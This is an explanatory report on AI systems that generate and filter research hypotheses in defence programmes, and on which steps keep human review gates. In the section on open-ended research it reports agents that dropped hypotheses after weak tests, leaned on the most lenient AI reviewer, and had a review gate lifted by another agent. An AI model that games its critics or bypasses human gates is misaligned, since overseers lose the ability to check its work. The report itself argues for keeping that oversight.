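# Using AI-generated hypotheses in defence research, and what human review to keep

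## How AI-generated hypotheses enter defence research

Defence research is scientific and engineering work that a state funds to build military technology or to protect itself against someone else's. It relies on hypotheses, which are testable statements that something is true or can be made to work, for instance that a certain ceramic will survive the heat of very fast flight. AI systems can now propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Defence agencies, most visibly the American ones, are funding AI systems that generate hypotheses and others that judge which hypotheses are worth testing.

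### The steps of the pipeline

For example, a programme that needs a heat-resistant coating for a hypersonic aircraft (one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound) goes through roughly six steps.

1. Someone poses a question: which coating will protect the leading edge of the wing?
2. Someone answers with a hypothesis: compound X will hold for ten minutes at 2,000 °C. Once its author puts it forward for assessment, it is a claim.
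3. A reviewer judges its feasibility, which means whether a skilled team with adequate resources could achieve what the claim states, using current science and technology.
4. A laboratory runs the experiment. It makes the coating, heats it in a furnace and measures what is left.
5. A programme manager, the official who chooses and oversees the research a defence agency funds, decides whether to pay for further work such as a flight test.
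6. Engineers build the coating into an aircraft, and a crew flies it.

An AI system that takes over step 2 is a generator. One that takes over step 3, by scoring hypotheses and deciding or advising which go forward, is a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator proposes 1,000 coatings, that 50 of them would really work, and that the furnace has room for 100 tests a year. The filter picks 100, of which 40 are good. The other 60 are false accepts, which are wrong hypotheses that the filter lets through. The 10 good coatings it leaves out are false rejects. This filter is worth having, since 100 coatings picked at random would contain about 5 good ones. A false accept wastes a test, but the test exposes the error if the experiment is sound and nobody skips it, whereas a false reject goes undetected because nobody makes the coating.

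A review gate is a point in the pipeline where work stops until a named person decides whether it can continue. The laboratory might put one before the furnace, where a materials scientist must approve the list of 100, and another before the programme manager commits money. What the reviewer sees matters as much as where the gate is placed. A scientist who receives only the list of 100 can remove false accepts but cannot restore false rejects, because they are not on the list.

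Anyone who sets up such a pipeline has to settle how much of the work machines may do and which decisions people must keep. These are separate questions, because a person can keep the decision at a step where a machine does nearly all the work. A person may also sign off on a decision that a machine has in effect already made.

### What DARPA has asked machines to do

In 2023, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, started an effort called Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery, or FoundSci. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. DARPA's outline, *FoundSci*, describes an "autonomous scientist" that would generate creative hypotheses and experiments, refine those hypotheses, and use measures of its own uncertainty to choose what to learn next. According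 to Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers*, published in November 2023, DARPA offered a modest sum of up to $1 million and wanted at least a tenfold gain in both time efficiency and the size of problem the system could handle. Alvaro Velasquez, the programme manager, compared the idea to tools that write code for programmers and said it was "not meant to replace the human scientist".

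In 2023, DARPA assumed that AI systems could not generate novel hypotheses. But its April 2026 call for proposals, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)*, cites systems in materials science and biomedicine as examples of AI that generates hypotheses, runs experiments or computations, and refines the results without human intervention.

The more hypotheses an AI generates, the more work it takes to judge them, and DARPA's SciFy (Scientific Feasibility) programme is an attempt to automate that judgement. DARPA's *SciFy* warns that a fast generator of convincing but wrong science could disrupt the American technology base during a pandemic or a military crisis, and that false claims about capability can hide what a state's forces are really able to do. Checking one such claim by hand takes deep expertise, and often access to the technology itself. SciFy breaks a claim into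 parts that a machine can verify, then checks whether parts that are each possible alone would work together. The programme's security concerns are mostly about claims from outside. Sorting hypotheses from an in-house generator is a related use, but a tool that works well on outside claims would still need to be tested for it.

MATHBAC hands over more of the research to agents, which are AI programs that pursue a task over many steps, use tools and exchange messages with one another. DARPA wants a mathematical theory of how groups of agents should communicate, and it measures success by the "campaign". A campaign starts when a human poses an unsolved scientific problem. The agents then do all the work, and the campaign ends when they return one or more solutions that computation or experiment can confirm.

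The first phase lasts 16 months, with awards of at most $2 million each. Some teams work on the communication itself, while others must extract general laws from data. In the first test for this second group, agents trained only on literature that predates a known discovery have to rediscover it, and the team has to show that the training texts neither contain the answer nor deliberately hint at it. The agents then have to find at least one previously unknown law from fresh data. DARPA's example of a very hard goal is to rediscover the periodic table and then find an equivalent for molecules. Rediscoveries can be checked against the known answer, so the main weakness of that test is that the training texts may leak it. Somebody must judge whether a proposed new law is real or a coincidence, because there is no known answer to compare it with. DARPA plans to pay a separate verification team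 to set problems for each group and assess the results, so that developers do not evaluate their own work.

In a planned second phase of 18 months, the agents could retrain themselves, rewrite their code, update their shared knowledge or create new agents. DARPA expects them to outperform a group of human experts by a wide margin. These changes would make review harder, because an error rate measured early in a campaign may no longer hold after the agents have altered themselves.

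In the same document, DARPA acknowledges the current limits of AI by repeating a remark chemists made in 2021, that their AI tools could find new molecules and reactions but could not have found the periodic table, because searching for solutions differs from searching for hypotheses. DARPA also limits MATHBAC to scientific subjects, partly because science offers a clear way to validate an answer.

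The other call of April 2026, DARPA's *Automated Discovery for Design and Control of Turbulent Systems (AutoDIDACTS)* (2026), seeks AI methods that derive principles of aircraft design directly from experimental data. The obstacle is turbulence, the chaotic swirling of a fluid. The computation needed to simulate it in full grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, a measure of how prone a flow is to turbulence, so doubling that number requires about eight times as much computation. Wind tunnels for the fastest flows are extremely expensive and yield little data per run. DARPA therefore wants tabletop experiments, for example in ultracold gases or superfluid helium, that produce large amounts of data. The AI methods are meant to find rules in these data that apply "from tiny drones to hypersonic vehicles" (DARPA, *AutoDIDACTS*, 2026).

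Some of DARPA's conditions would suit any pipeline of this sort. The agency may reject a proposal that relies on computed data alone, since a model trained on simulations reproduces their flaws. Proposers must also explain how people could interpret the machine's findings and connect them to established theory. For example, a model's predictions of the lift on a wing in slow, unsteady air should converge on the classical lift formulas as conditions approach those in which the formulas hold. This check takes little effort and needs no new experiment, but a model can pass it and still be wrong where no formula exists.

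AutoDIDACTS also depends on the hypothesis that a cold gas on a bench and the air around an aircraft obey the same large-scale laws. DARPA points to growing experimental evidence for this. Where the hypothesis fails, the machine would produce a rule that holds for the gas but not for the air around the aircraft, and only a test in aircraft conditions would reveal the error. The programme runs for 48 months. Like MATHBAC, it so far shows what DARPA wants machines to do but provides little evidence of how well they will do it.

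### The Department of War joins the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, involves much larger sums. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, starting at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers. In July 2026 it grew to more than 15 agencies and more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, was among the agencies that joined. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), which counts 20 agencies, puts the department's share at over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

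Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, connected these figures with quantum computing and biomanufacturing, so they should not be read as a budget for AI-generated hypotheses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative* describes DB-FORGE as the cornerstone of the investment. The department is building this computing environment for biotechnology and biosecurity with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, at $30 million in the first year and $150 million in the second. It is also contributing decades of aeronautical, hydrodynamic, acoustic and sensor data. The 2027 figure is a plan, and money for the wider mission was in doubt when the think tank IFP published *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. Congress was still considering a $1.2 billion request for an Energy Department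 office that would support Genesis, and the House had signalled that it would leave the money out.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* has an official list of 33 challenges, one of which is to design conventional and nuclear weapon components with "agentic workflows", chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. The agents would turn requirements into simulations, design the tests likely to yield the most information, and sort the results so that experts look first at the most important data. The stated aim is to cut development from years to months. Designers, physicists and engineers would "monitor and steer the process". This is weaker than a review gate, because people can monitor a process that never stops for their decision. The sorting also deserves attention because it effectively filters what the experts see.

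A related challenge concerns materials for nuclear weapons. The AI workflow is meant to invent and test new methods of purifying plutonium and "deliver only the best options to scientists for review", which would cut development from months to days. Like the materials scientist with the list of 100 coatings, these scientists would review only the options that remained after generation and filtering. In another challenge, on nuclear deterrence, the Department of Energy promises to keep weapon professionals "responsible for high-consequence technical judgment", but it does not define which judgements those are.

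There are few public results. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle developed with AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. NNSA (2026) called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform and reported a much shorter schedule and lower cost. These claims come from the agency that developed the vehicle, and they concern vehicle design more than new discoveries.

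The latest Genesis Mission awards look civilian. In October the Department of Energy granted $159 million to 12 projects and put the first year's total at 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). (The department now often writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "AI", so a search for "AI" alone may miss some of its documents.) *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) describes all twelve, from fusion to enzyme design, and presents none as weapons work. Yet *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (Scientific American, 2026) argues that the first public challenges do not fit the department's description of the mission as a drive for scientific discovery. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a list of public awards would not show classified projects.

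All these programmes are American, and our knowledge of them comes from unclassified documents. This evidence does not show how far Britain, other NATO members or China have gone. DARPA does cite a partnership between the British government and Google DeepMind, which covers security as well as prosperity, as a sign of interest in such systems.

### Why defence differs from civil science

Civil science catches many of its errors after publication, when other laboratories try to repeat a result and fail, but secrecy weakens that safeguard. To repeat a classified experiment, a team needs clearance, the data and the right equipment, and perhaps only one laboratory in the country has all three. The difficulty varies by subject: a university with the right apparatus could repeat an experiment on turbulence in a cold gas, but hardly anyone could repeat a test on a weapon component. If the filter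 accepts a false claim and the claim's own experiment fails to expose it, the claim can go on to funding and use with nobody outside able to object. Secrecy also makes the filter harder to test, because the scientists best able to supply difficult cases may not be allowed to see the claims. Military & Aerospace Electronics identifies a related problem with the department's data, whose value for training and validating AI will depend on making them usable while keeping sensitive material under control.

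The subjects are often dangerous as well. Researchers usually test a doubtful hypothesis, but a test with plutonium carries risks and occupies a scarce facility, so the judgement made before testing matters more. In some fields a correct hypothesis is itself dangerous. If a generator proposes a way to make a pathogen more harmful, a high feasibility score is a reason for alarm, but a filter based only on feasibility would send the proposal forward.

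Rivals can benefit from a false accept, which wastes money and testing time, or from a false reject, which leaves a good idea for another state to find. They might also try to cause these errors, for example by publishing many plausible falsehoods in the scientific literature that generators and filters use. A similar danger led DARPA to start SciFy.

Rivalry is also the main official argument for automating more of the pipeline. The Department of Energy reasons that adversaries intend to speed up their own weapon development and that the United States "cannot risk falling behind". The argument is sound for time saved on setting up simulations, where mistakes do little harm and later tests can catch them. It is much weaker for time saved by cutting the tests. An error that a week of furnace testing would have revealed may then stay hidden until the weapon is in service, and an adversary may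 find it first.

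## Deciding which research steps to delegate

Scientists who build or study AI systems give several reasons besides rivalry to hand research steps to machines. There is an objection to each, which helps show which steps a defence programme can safely delegate.

### The case for delegating widely

AI systems already produce more candidates than people can review. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives the example of GNoME, a model that identified 2.2 million candidate crystal structures. At one minute each, a materials scientist would need about 18 years of full-time work to review them. King, who helped build the early robot scientist Adam, concludes that selecting hypotheses is as important as generating them. But delegating generation creates the backlog, and a programme can also reduce it by generating fewer hypotheses, so the backlog justifies an automatic filter only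 if the filter chooses well.

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, can also connect fields whose specialists never read each other's work. King gives a classic example from before LLMs existed. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another group found that fish oil thins blood. Nobody had connected the two findings, which together suggested fish oil as a treatment. Machines can search for such links on a scale that no person can match. King adds that most of the enormous number of possible links in a large body of literature are meaningless, so although breadth of reading is a reason to let machines propose hypotheses, it is a poor reason to let them decide which to accept.

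Human panels also have faults. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses derived from the scientists' own recent papers. A hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The caution was strongest in biology and medicine, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments. Defence laboratories with scarce test facilities probably have the same incentive to be cautious. Panels are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

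Automatic judges do not yet solve this problem. Bao and colleagues gave three AI models the same rating instructions as the scientists, and the models' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better, but a filter trained this way may also learn the scientists' caution.

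The Department of Energy's argument that rivals will not wait applies only to steps that limit the pace of research. If the furnace can run only 100 tests a year, a generator ten times faster does not increase the number of coatings tested. It may improve the choice of coatings, but that again depends on the filter.

### The case against

The most common objection is that readers cannot infer competence from an LLM's fluent text. They can to some extent with a human author, because people who write precisely about a subject have usually studied it. King warns that a model may present a known idea as new, or invent a mechanism with no physical meaning, in equally fluent prose. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an audit of an AI scientist called KOSMOS in radiation biology, gives a similar warning and reports one clear success, one failure and one ambiguous result. Three cases are too few to estimate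 an error rate, but the audit's method offers a reply to the objection. The auditors insisted on claims that data could prove false and then tested them, and once a hypothesis has passed a sound test, it no longer matters how persuasive the text was.

Another objection is that models trained on the same literature share its errors, so one model is a poor check on another. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in ten. If they err independently, all three will miss only one error in a thousand, but if they all miss the same errors, they will still miss one in ten. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which each study's result is the sum of the true effect, a bias common to AI-assisted studies, and random error. Averaging more studies reduces the random error but not the common bias.

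Bao and colleagues also found signs of this sameness in real models. Chat models that answer without working through intermediate steps proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, and models from one company were no more alike than models from different companies. Buying a generator and a filter from different suppliers may therefore add little independence. Every model was also less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect or difference. This matters in defence, where finding that an additive makes no difference can be valuable. Sameness can be reduced. Reasoning models, which do work through intermediate steps, produced more varied hypotheses, and King recommends deliberately varying the data, starting assumptions and search methods. A furnace test is more independent still, because its result does not depend on what a model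 learned from the literature.

Delegation may also erode the skills needed to check the work. Bolliet (2025), a Cambridge cosmologist whose team has automated much of its data analysis, notes that doctoral students typically take several years to learn the software involved. Students who never run such an analysis themselves may struggle to notice when an agent has run it wrongly. Bolliet answers that automation gives researchers more time for ideas, but the time saved does not replace the training that today's checkers got by doing the work. A laboratory could have its junior scientists do some analyses without agents each year. So far, the concern about research scientists losing these skills is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

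### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, made a broader objection in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that AI tools may lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and that the scientists may not realise it. They describe three illusions:

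- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do, because the tool predicts it well.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit the tool.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists believe the tool has no point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

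Defenders of AI tools can answer the worry about depth by pointing out that engineers have always used things that worked before anyone could explain them, but this answer holds only within the conditions already tested. King accepts that an accurate model can be useful without an explanation. But he points out that a model may predict well because it has found a real cause or because of a coincidence in its data, and more data of the same kind may not show which. For example, a test can show that a coating survives in a furnace, but whether it will also survive the vibration and thin air of flight depends on why it survived the test.

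The evidence on breadth is mixed. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million papers and found that the share of abstracts in medicine and social science that reported no null results rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, following years of decline. The timing fits Messeri and Crockett's warning but does not prove that AI was the cause. But human experts' preference for hypotheses like their own suggests that they are narrow too.

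A panel of experts is not fully objective either, and a laboratory can test a filter for bias on thousands of old cases, which would hardly be practical with a panel. This is a good reply if someone runs those tests. Messeri and Crockett's argument is about what users believe, so a more accurate tool would not remove the problem by itself and might make users less inclined to check.

### Separating generation from acceptance

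Most of these objections are much weaker against a machine that proposes hypotheses than against one that accepts them. King concludes that a reliable system should separate generating hypotheses from accepting them. The generator should produce varied candidates, including unlikely ones, and independent parts of the system should then try to eliminate them. Co-Scientist and Robin, two recent systems for biomedical research, already divide proposing and criticising among several agents.

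For the claim that compound X will protect a wing edge for ten minutes at 2,000 °C, King's procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Search for the closest earlier work and check whether the idea is new.
2. Translate the sentence into quantities a computer can handle, such as melting point, rate of oxidation and heat flow.
3. Check that the units and the logic are consistent.
4. Estimate how plausible the claim is before any test.
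5. Work out what a laboratory would observe if the claim were true, for example how much material should remain after ten minutes.
6. Find the experiment that would best distinguish this claim from its rivals, and reject the claim if no experiment could.

A generator can then propose speculative hypotheses at little risk, because its confidence doesn't affect the decision. King's example from mathematics is FunSearch, which paired an LLM that made proposals with a program that automatically rejected invalid ones.

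Separating the generator from the critic helps little if the critic shares the generator's blind spots or is too lenient. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), lists excessive leniency among the known faults of AI reviewers. Separation also helps little if the critic can only comment on hypotheses, because the generator can then carry on after a negative review and still decides what to accept.

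### Four tests for each step

The arguments so far suggest four questions to ask about any step before delegating it.

- **Verification:** how cheaply can someone check the output?
- **Cost:** what does an error cost?
- **Reversal:** can people undo the error?
- **Notice:** would anyone notice it?

Verification requires a check that does not share the AI's weaknesses. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) compares AI research systems by whether their checks are independent, reliable and tied to the real world. Li also recommends that every result be reported with the nearest stronger claim that the evidence does not support. For the coating, the report might say that it survived ten minutes in a furnace but has not been shown to survive flight.

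Some simple arithmetic helps to combine the tests. Suppose a machine's output is wrong with probability *p*, an error that gets through costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors. Checking every output pays when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

In this invented example, the chance of an error (*p*) is 5% and the chance that a check catches it (*d*) is 80%. If the error would waste a $20,000 furnace test, a check is worth up to $800. If it would lead to a pointless $10 million flight test, a check is worth up to $400,000, enough to pay several scientists for months. The loss (*L*) is smaller when people can undo the error, because it costs only the repair and the delay. A second model that tends to miss the same errors as the first has a low *d*, so its check is worth less, even if it is cheap.

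A laboratory estimates *p* from the errors it notices. If errors stay hidden, *p* looks small and checking looks like a waste of money. Whether the laboratory would notice an error therefore needs a separate test from whether it could verify the result. For example, a laboratory could verify any rejected coating by making it, but normally nobody does, so a wrong rejection would usually go unnoticed.

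The table applies the four tests to six steps. Its ratings are judgements about a typical programme, so a programme with unusual dangers or facilities should redo them.

| Step | Verification | Cost of an error | Reversal | Notice | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Hard: no right answer to compare with | High: all later work has the wrong aim | Possible, but the time is lost | Slow: each result may look sound | A person decides; a machine may suggest |
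| Generating hypotheses | Cheap for novelty, expensive for truth | Low if a filter and a test follow | Easy: discard the hypothesis | Wrong ones, yes; missing ones, no | Machine, except in fields where a correct hypothesis is dangerous |
| Filtering | Expensive: needs a test of each hypothesis | A wasted test, or a lost discovery | Possible if someone keeps the rejects | False accepts, usually; false rejects, hardly ever | Machine ranks; people also test some rejects |
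| Simulation | Cheap for the code, expensive for its match with reality | Low if an experiment follows, high if it replaces one | Easy: run it again | Only if someone compares it with measurements | Machine runs it; a person decides whether it can replace a test |
| Physical experiment | Expensive: repeat the test | Materials, equipment, possibly injury | Often impossible | Damage, yes; a bad measurement, perhaps not | Machine runs routine tests within limits; a person approves dangerous or scarce ones |
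| Funding | Results take years | High | Partly: stop the project | Funded failures, yes; good ideas left unfunded, no | A person decides; a machine may supply analysis |

Simulations are easy to misjudge because part of the work is so easy to check. King distinguishes verification in the narrow sense, which means checking whether the computer solved the equations correctly, from validation, which means checking whether they were the right equations for the real system. Agents can do much of the verification, but validation needs independent measurements. Adjusting a model until it fits old data is no substitute, since a flexible model can fit data and still be wrong. For example, a simulation of the coating might solve every equation correctly but omit a chemical reaction that begins at 1,900 °C.

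King notes that AI must be more reliable in the laboratory, because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard, while a wrong sentence would only mislead. He also observes that science is a friendlier setting for AI than war or politics because nature does not try to deceive anyone. In defence research, this holds for physical experiments but not for the literature, where a rival may have planted falsehoods. A step that relies on reading therefore needs more checking than it would in civil science.

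The ratings also depend on one another. Generation is safe to delegate because a filter and an experiment come after it. If a programme later drops the experiment and relies on simulation, errors in generation do more damage and are harder to notice, even though the generator has not changed. Anyone who automates a step should re-rate the earlier steps.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

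Mathematics should be the easiest subject to delegate, and for some results it is. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quartz (2026) reports that no step was left unproved. An outsider who doubts such a proof can run the checker. King considers this a much stronger guarantee than a written argument from an LLM, which may contain a subtle error.

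The next release was far larger: on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. A proof checker would have caught the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

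The 17 faulty or unclear manuscripts out of 722 (2.4%) are only those found almost at once. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A defence buyer should ask a supplier for the same information, because the buyer can't work out a success rate without the number of attempts.

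There were too few human readers to check the unverified manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field of number theory and found seven relevant. Only one had a formal proof. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. A defence pipeline could similarly move forward only those results that have passed an independent check, and hold the rest until someone has checked them.

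Buzzard's seven out of thirty is also relevant to who should set the questions. Some of the problems were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had chosen them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that anybody needed the conclusion or that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted holds that machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding, collective verification and responsibility.

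The larger limit for defence is that very few hypotheses are purely mathematical. A machine-checked proof could show that a coating survives according to a set of equations, but, as King points out, only an experiment can show that the equations describe the coating.

### Open-ended research, where nobody can

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the opposite case, in which no program can score the answer. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments. It could use the web, but the answers were not available there.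 The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, as well as reviewing literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one software bug and a few practical matters. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and nine expected this to happen, but it did not. Even people who study these systems closely can misjudge which step will fail, which is a good reason to try a delegated step on a small scale first.

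The agents failed mostly at choosing which hypotheses to pursue. The original authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents then discarded those hypotheses after small, weak experiments, starting with the most ambitious, and ended up with the least interesting. Some of the discarded hypotheses may have been wrongly rejected. A manager who saw only the final paper would not have known they existed.

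The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. This reviewer raised many of the same faults as the human experts, mixed in with numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. The critic was separate from the agents but could not stop their work. Kirgis and colleagues had also banned the agents from writing during the first 48 hours, so that they would explore, but allowed a second agent to lift the ban if it thought the exploration sufficient. A review gate offers little protection against haste if another machine can open it, and one agent settled on its method after five hours.

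The experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers were good judges who only lacked authority, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. The study also covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better. Until someone reports such results, a defence programme has good evidence for delegating the engineering of an open-ended project, but little for delegating the decision to abandon a hypothesis.

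### A cosmology team that removed the human

Bolliet's team in Cambridge built a version of CMBAGENT, its system of AI agents for analysing telescope data, that runs without human feedback. In a prototype, a person had to give feedback after every agent's output, but the team found that additional agents could replace most of it. Some agents write code, others interpret results, and one design includes a "hater" that criticises the work. The first version of CMBAGENT reproduced an advanced analysis in minutes instead of hours.

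The task made this possible because its results were easy to check. The agents received data and a set of assumptions about how the universe works, and had to find the most likely values of quantities such as its age. When others have already done an analysis, a wrong answer stands out against the known result. An error wastes only a few minutes of computing, and anyone can run the analysis again. The nearest defence equivalent might be reanalysing old wind-tunnel data with an established model.

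Even for this task, King warns that if the assumptions leave out an important process, the calculated values may shift to compensate and look more precise than they should. Adding agents would not help if they all worked from the same assumptions. Bolliet also does not give error rates for the versions with and without human feedback, so his account shows that the task could be finished without people, but not whether, or by how much, removing them reduced accuracy.

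The same team's next system, Denario, goes from an idea to a finished paper. For this system the researchers returned to human review, checking by hand that the generated papers made sense. They now want to automate that evaluation. A new finding has no published answer to check it against, so this would remove the human check at the point where verification starts to take a lot of work. A defence laboratory that copies the Cambridge design should keep a scientist checking the papers until it has measured how often the automatic evaluation is wrong.

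## Generating the hypotheses

Two well-documented hypothesis generators are Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on both. The papers deal with medicine, where a test on cells in a dish costs far less than a flight test, so their results may not carry over to defence.

### How a generator works

Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a system of several agents, built with the company's Gemini model, that repeatedly generates, debates and improves hypotheses. For the heat-resistant coating, it would work roughly like this:

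1. A scientist describes the goal in ordinary language, with any constraints.
2. Agents search the web and specialist databases for relevant work, such as papers on ceramics with very high melting points.
3. A generation agent turns this material into candidates, for example "compound X will hold for ten minutes at 2,000 °C".
4. A reflection agent criticises each candidate, much as a journal's reviewer would.
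5. A ranking agent compares candidates in pairs, stages a debate over each pair and picks a winner.
6. An evolution agent simplifies candidates, combines the best ones or writes very different ones. A meta-review agent looks for faults that recur in the reviews and debates, and passes them back to the other agents. The cycle then repeats.

The contests in step 5 follow the style of Elo, the rating system used in chess, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*. In standard Elo, the expected chance that A beats B depends only on their ratings, *R*(A) and *R*(B):

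*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

The winner then takes points from the loser, and more if the result was a surprise. Suppose A has 1,600 points, B has 1,200, and the winner can take at most 32 points. A should win 91% of the time, so it gains only 3 points if it wins and loses 29 if B wins.

A high rating means that an AI judge has tended to favour a hypothesis over others in debates. Even if every candidate is wrong, one will rank first. The judge may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the hypotheses, because the whole system runs on Gemini. And 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs, far too many to debate, so a candidate that enters late may be rated on only a few debates. The ranking therefore cannot replace a separate feasibility score.

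Robin also analyses experimental results. Starting from a disease, it reads the literature, proposes a biological process to target and a way to measure it, and lists drugs that might work. People run the experiment, then an agent called Finch analyses the data several times independently and combines the conclusions. Robin uses these to propose the next experiment. Human analysis is a better check than repetition, which does not remove a mistake that Finch makes every time. According to Clinical Laboratory International, human analysts worked on the same raw data and confirmed Finch's conclusions.

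### What laboratories have tested

Google's researchers tested Co-Scientist by using it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They showed its 30 highest-ranked proposals to human experts, who chose five drugs for laboratory tests. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *AI co-scientist an agent that generates research hypotheses aiding drug discovery*.

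Five tests are a small sample, so three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true success rate. That rate also reflects both the machine's proposals and the judgement of the experts who chose from them. A defence laboratory that tested the top five without such experts might do worse. The five tests also cannot show how many of the other 25 proposals would have worked.

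In another project, at Stanford University, Co-Scientist identified three epigenetic modifiers, molecules that switch genes on or off, as possible causes of liver scarring. It also suggested existing drugs that act on them. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments validated these hypotheses, though this is a company's summary of its own product. In the third case, on antimicrobial resistance, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation that researchers at Imperial College London had already confirmed by experiment but had not yet published. This is a useful kind of test because the researchers already knew the answer and the literature did not contain it, at least not in full.

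Robin proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, and KL001, an experimental compound, as successful. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment, which suggested that the gene ABCA1 is part of the mechanism. FutureHouse (2025) has since reported validation in human retinal cells, and believes that nobody had previously proposed KL001's mechanism, which works through the cells' daily rhythm.

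These are all early laboratory results. Robin's developers note that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and both teams say a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". The published successes show that these systems can produce hypotheses worth testing, but they don't give a success rate that a defence programme could use in planning.

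### What the user has to choose

The first choice is how narrowly to state the goal. Hypotheses for a narrow goal are easier to test and compare. A broad goal leaves more room for surprises, but it also leaves the machine to select what counts as interesting, and there is less evidence that machines do this well. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), a review and test of hypothesis discovery, points out that many benchmarks set the goal or the list of right answers in advance, so they cannot credit a well-supported proposal outside the list.

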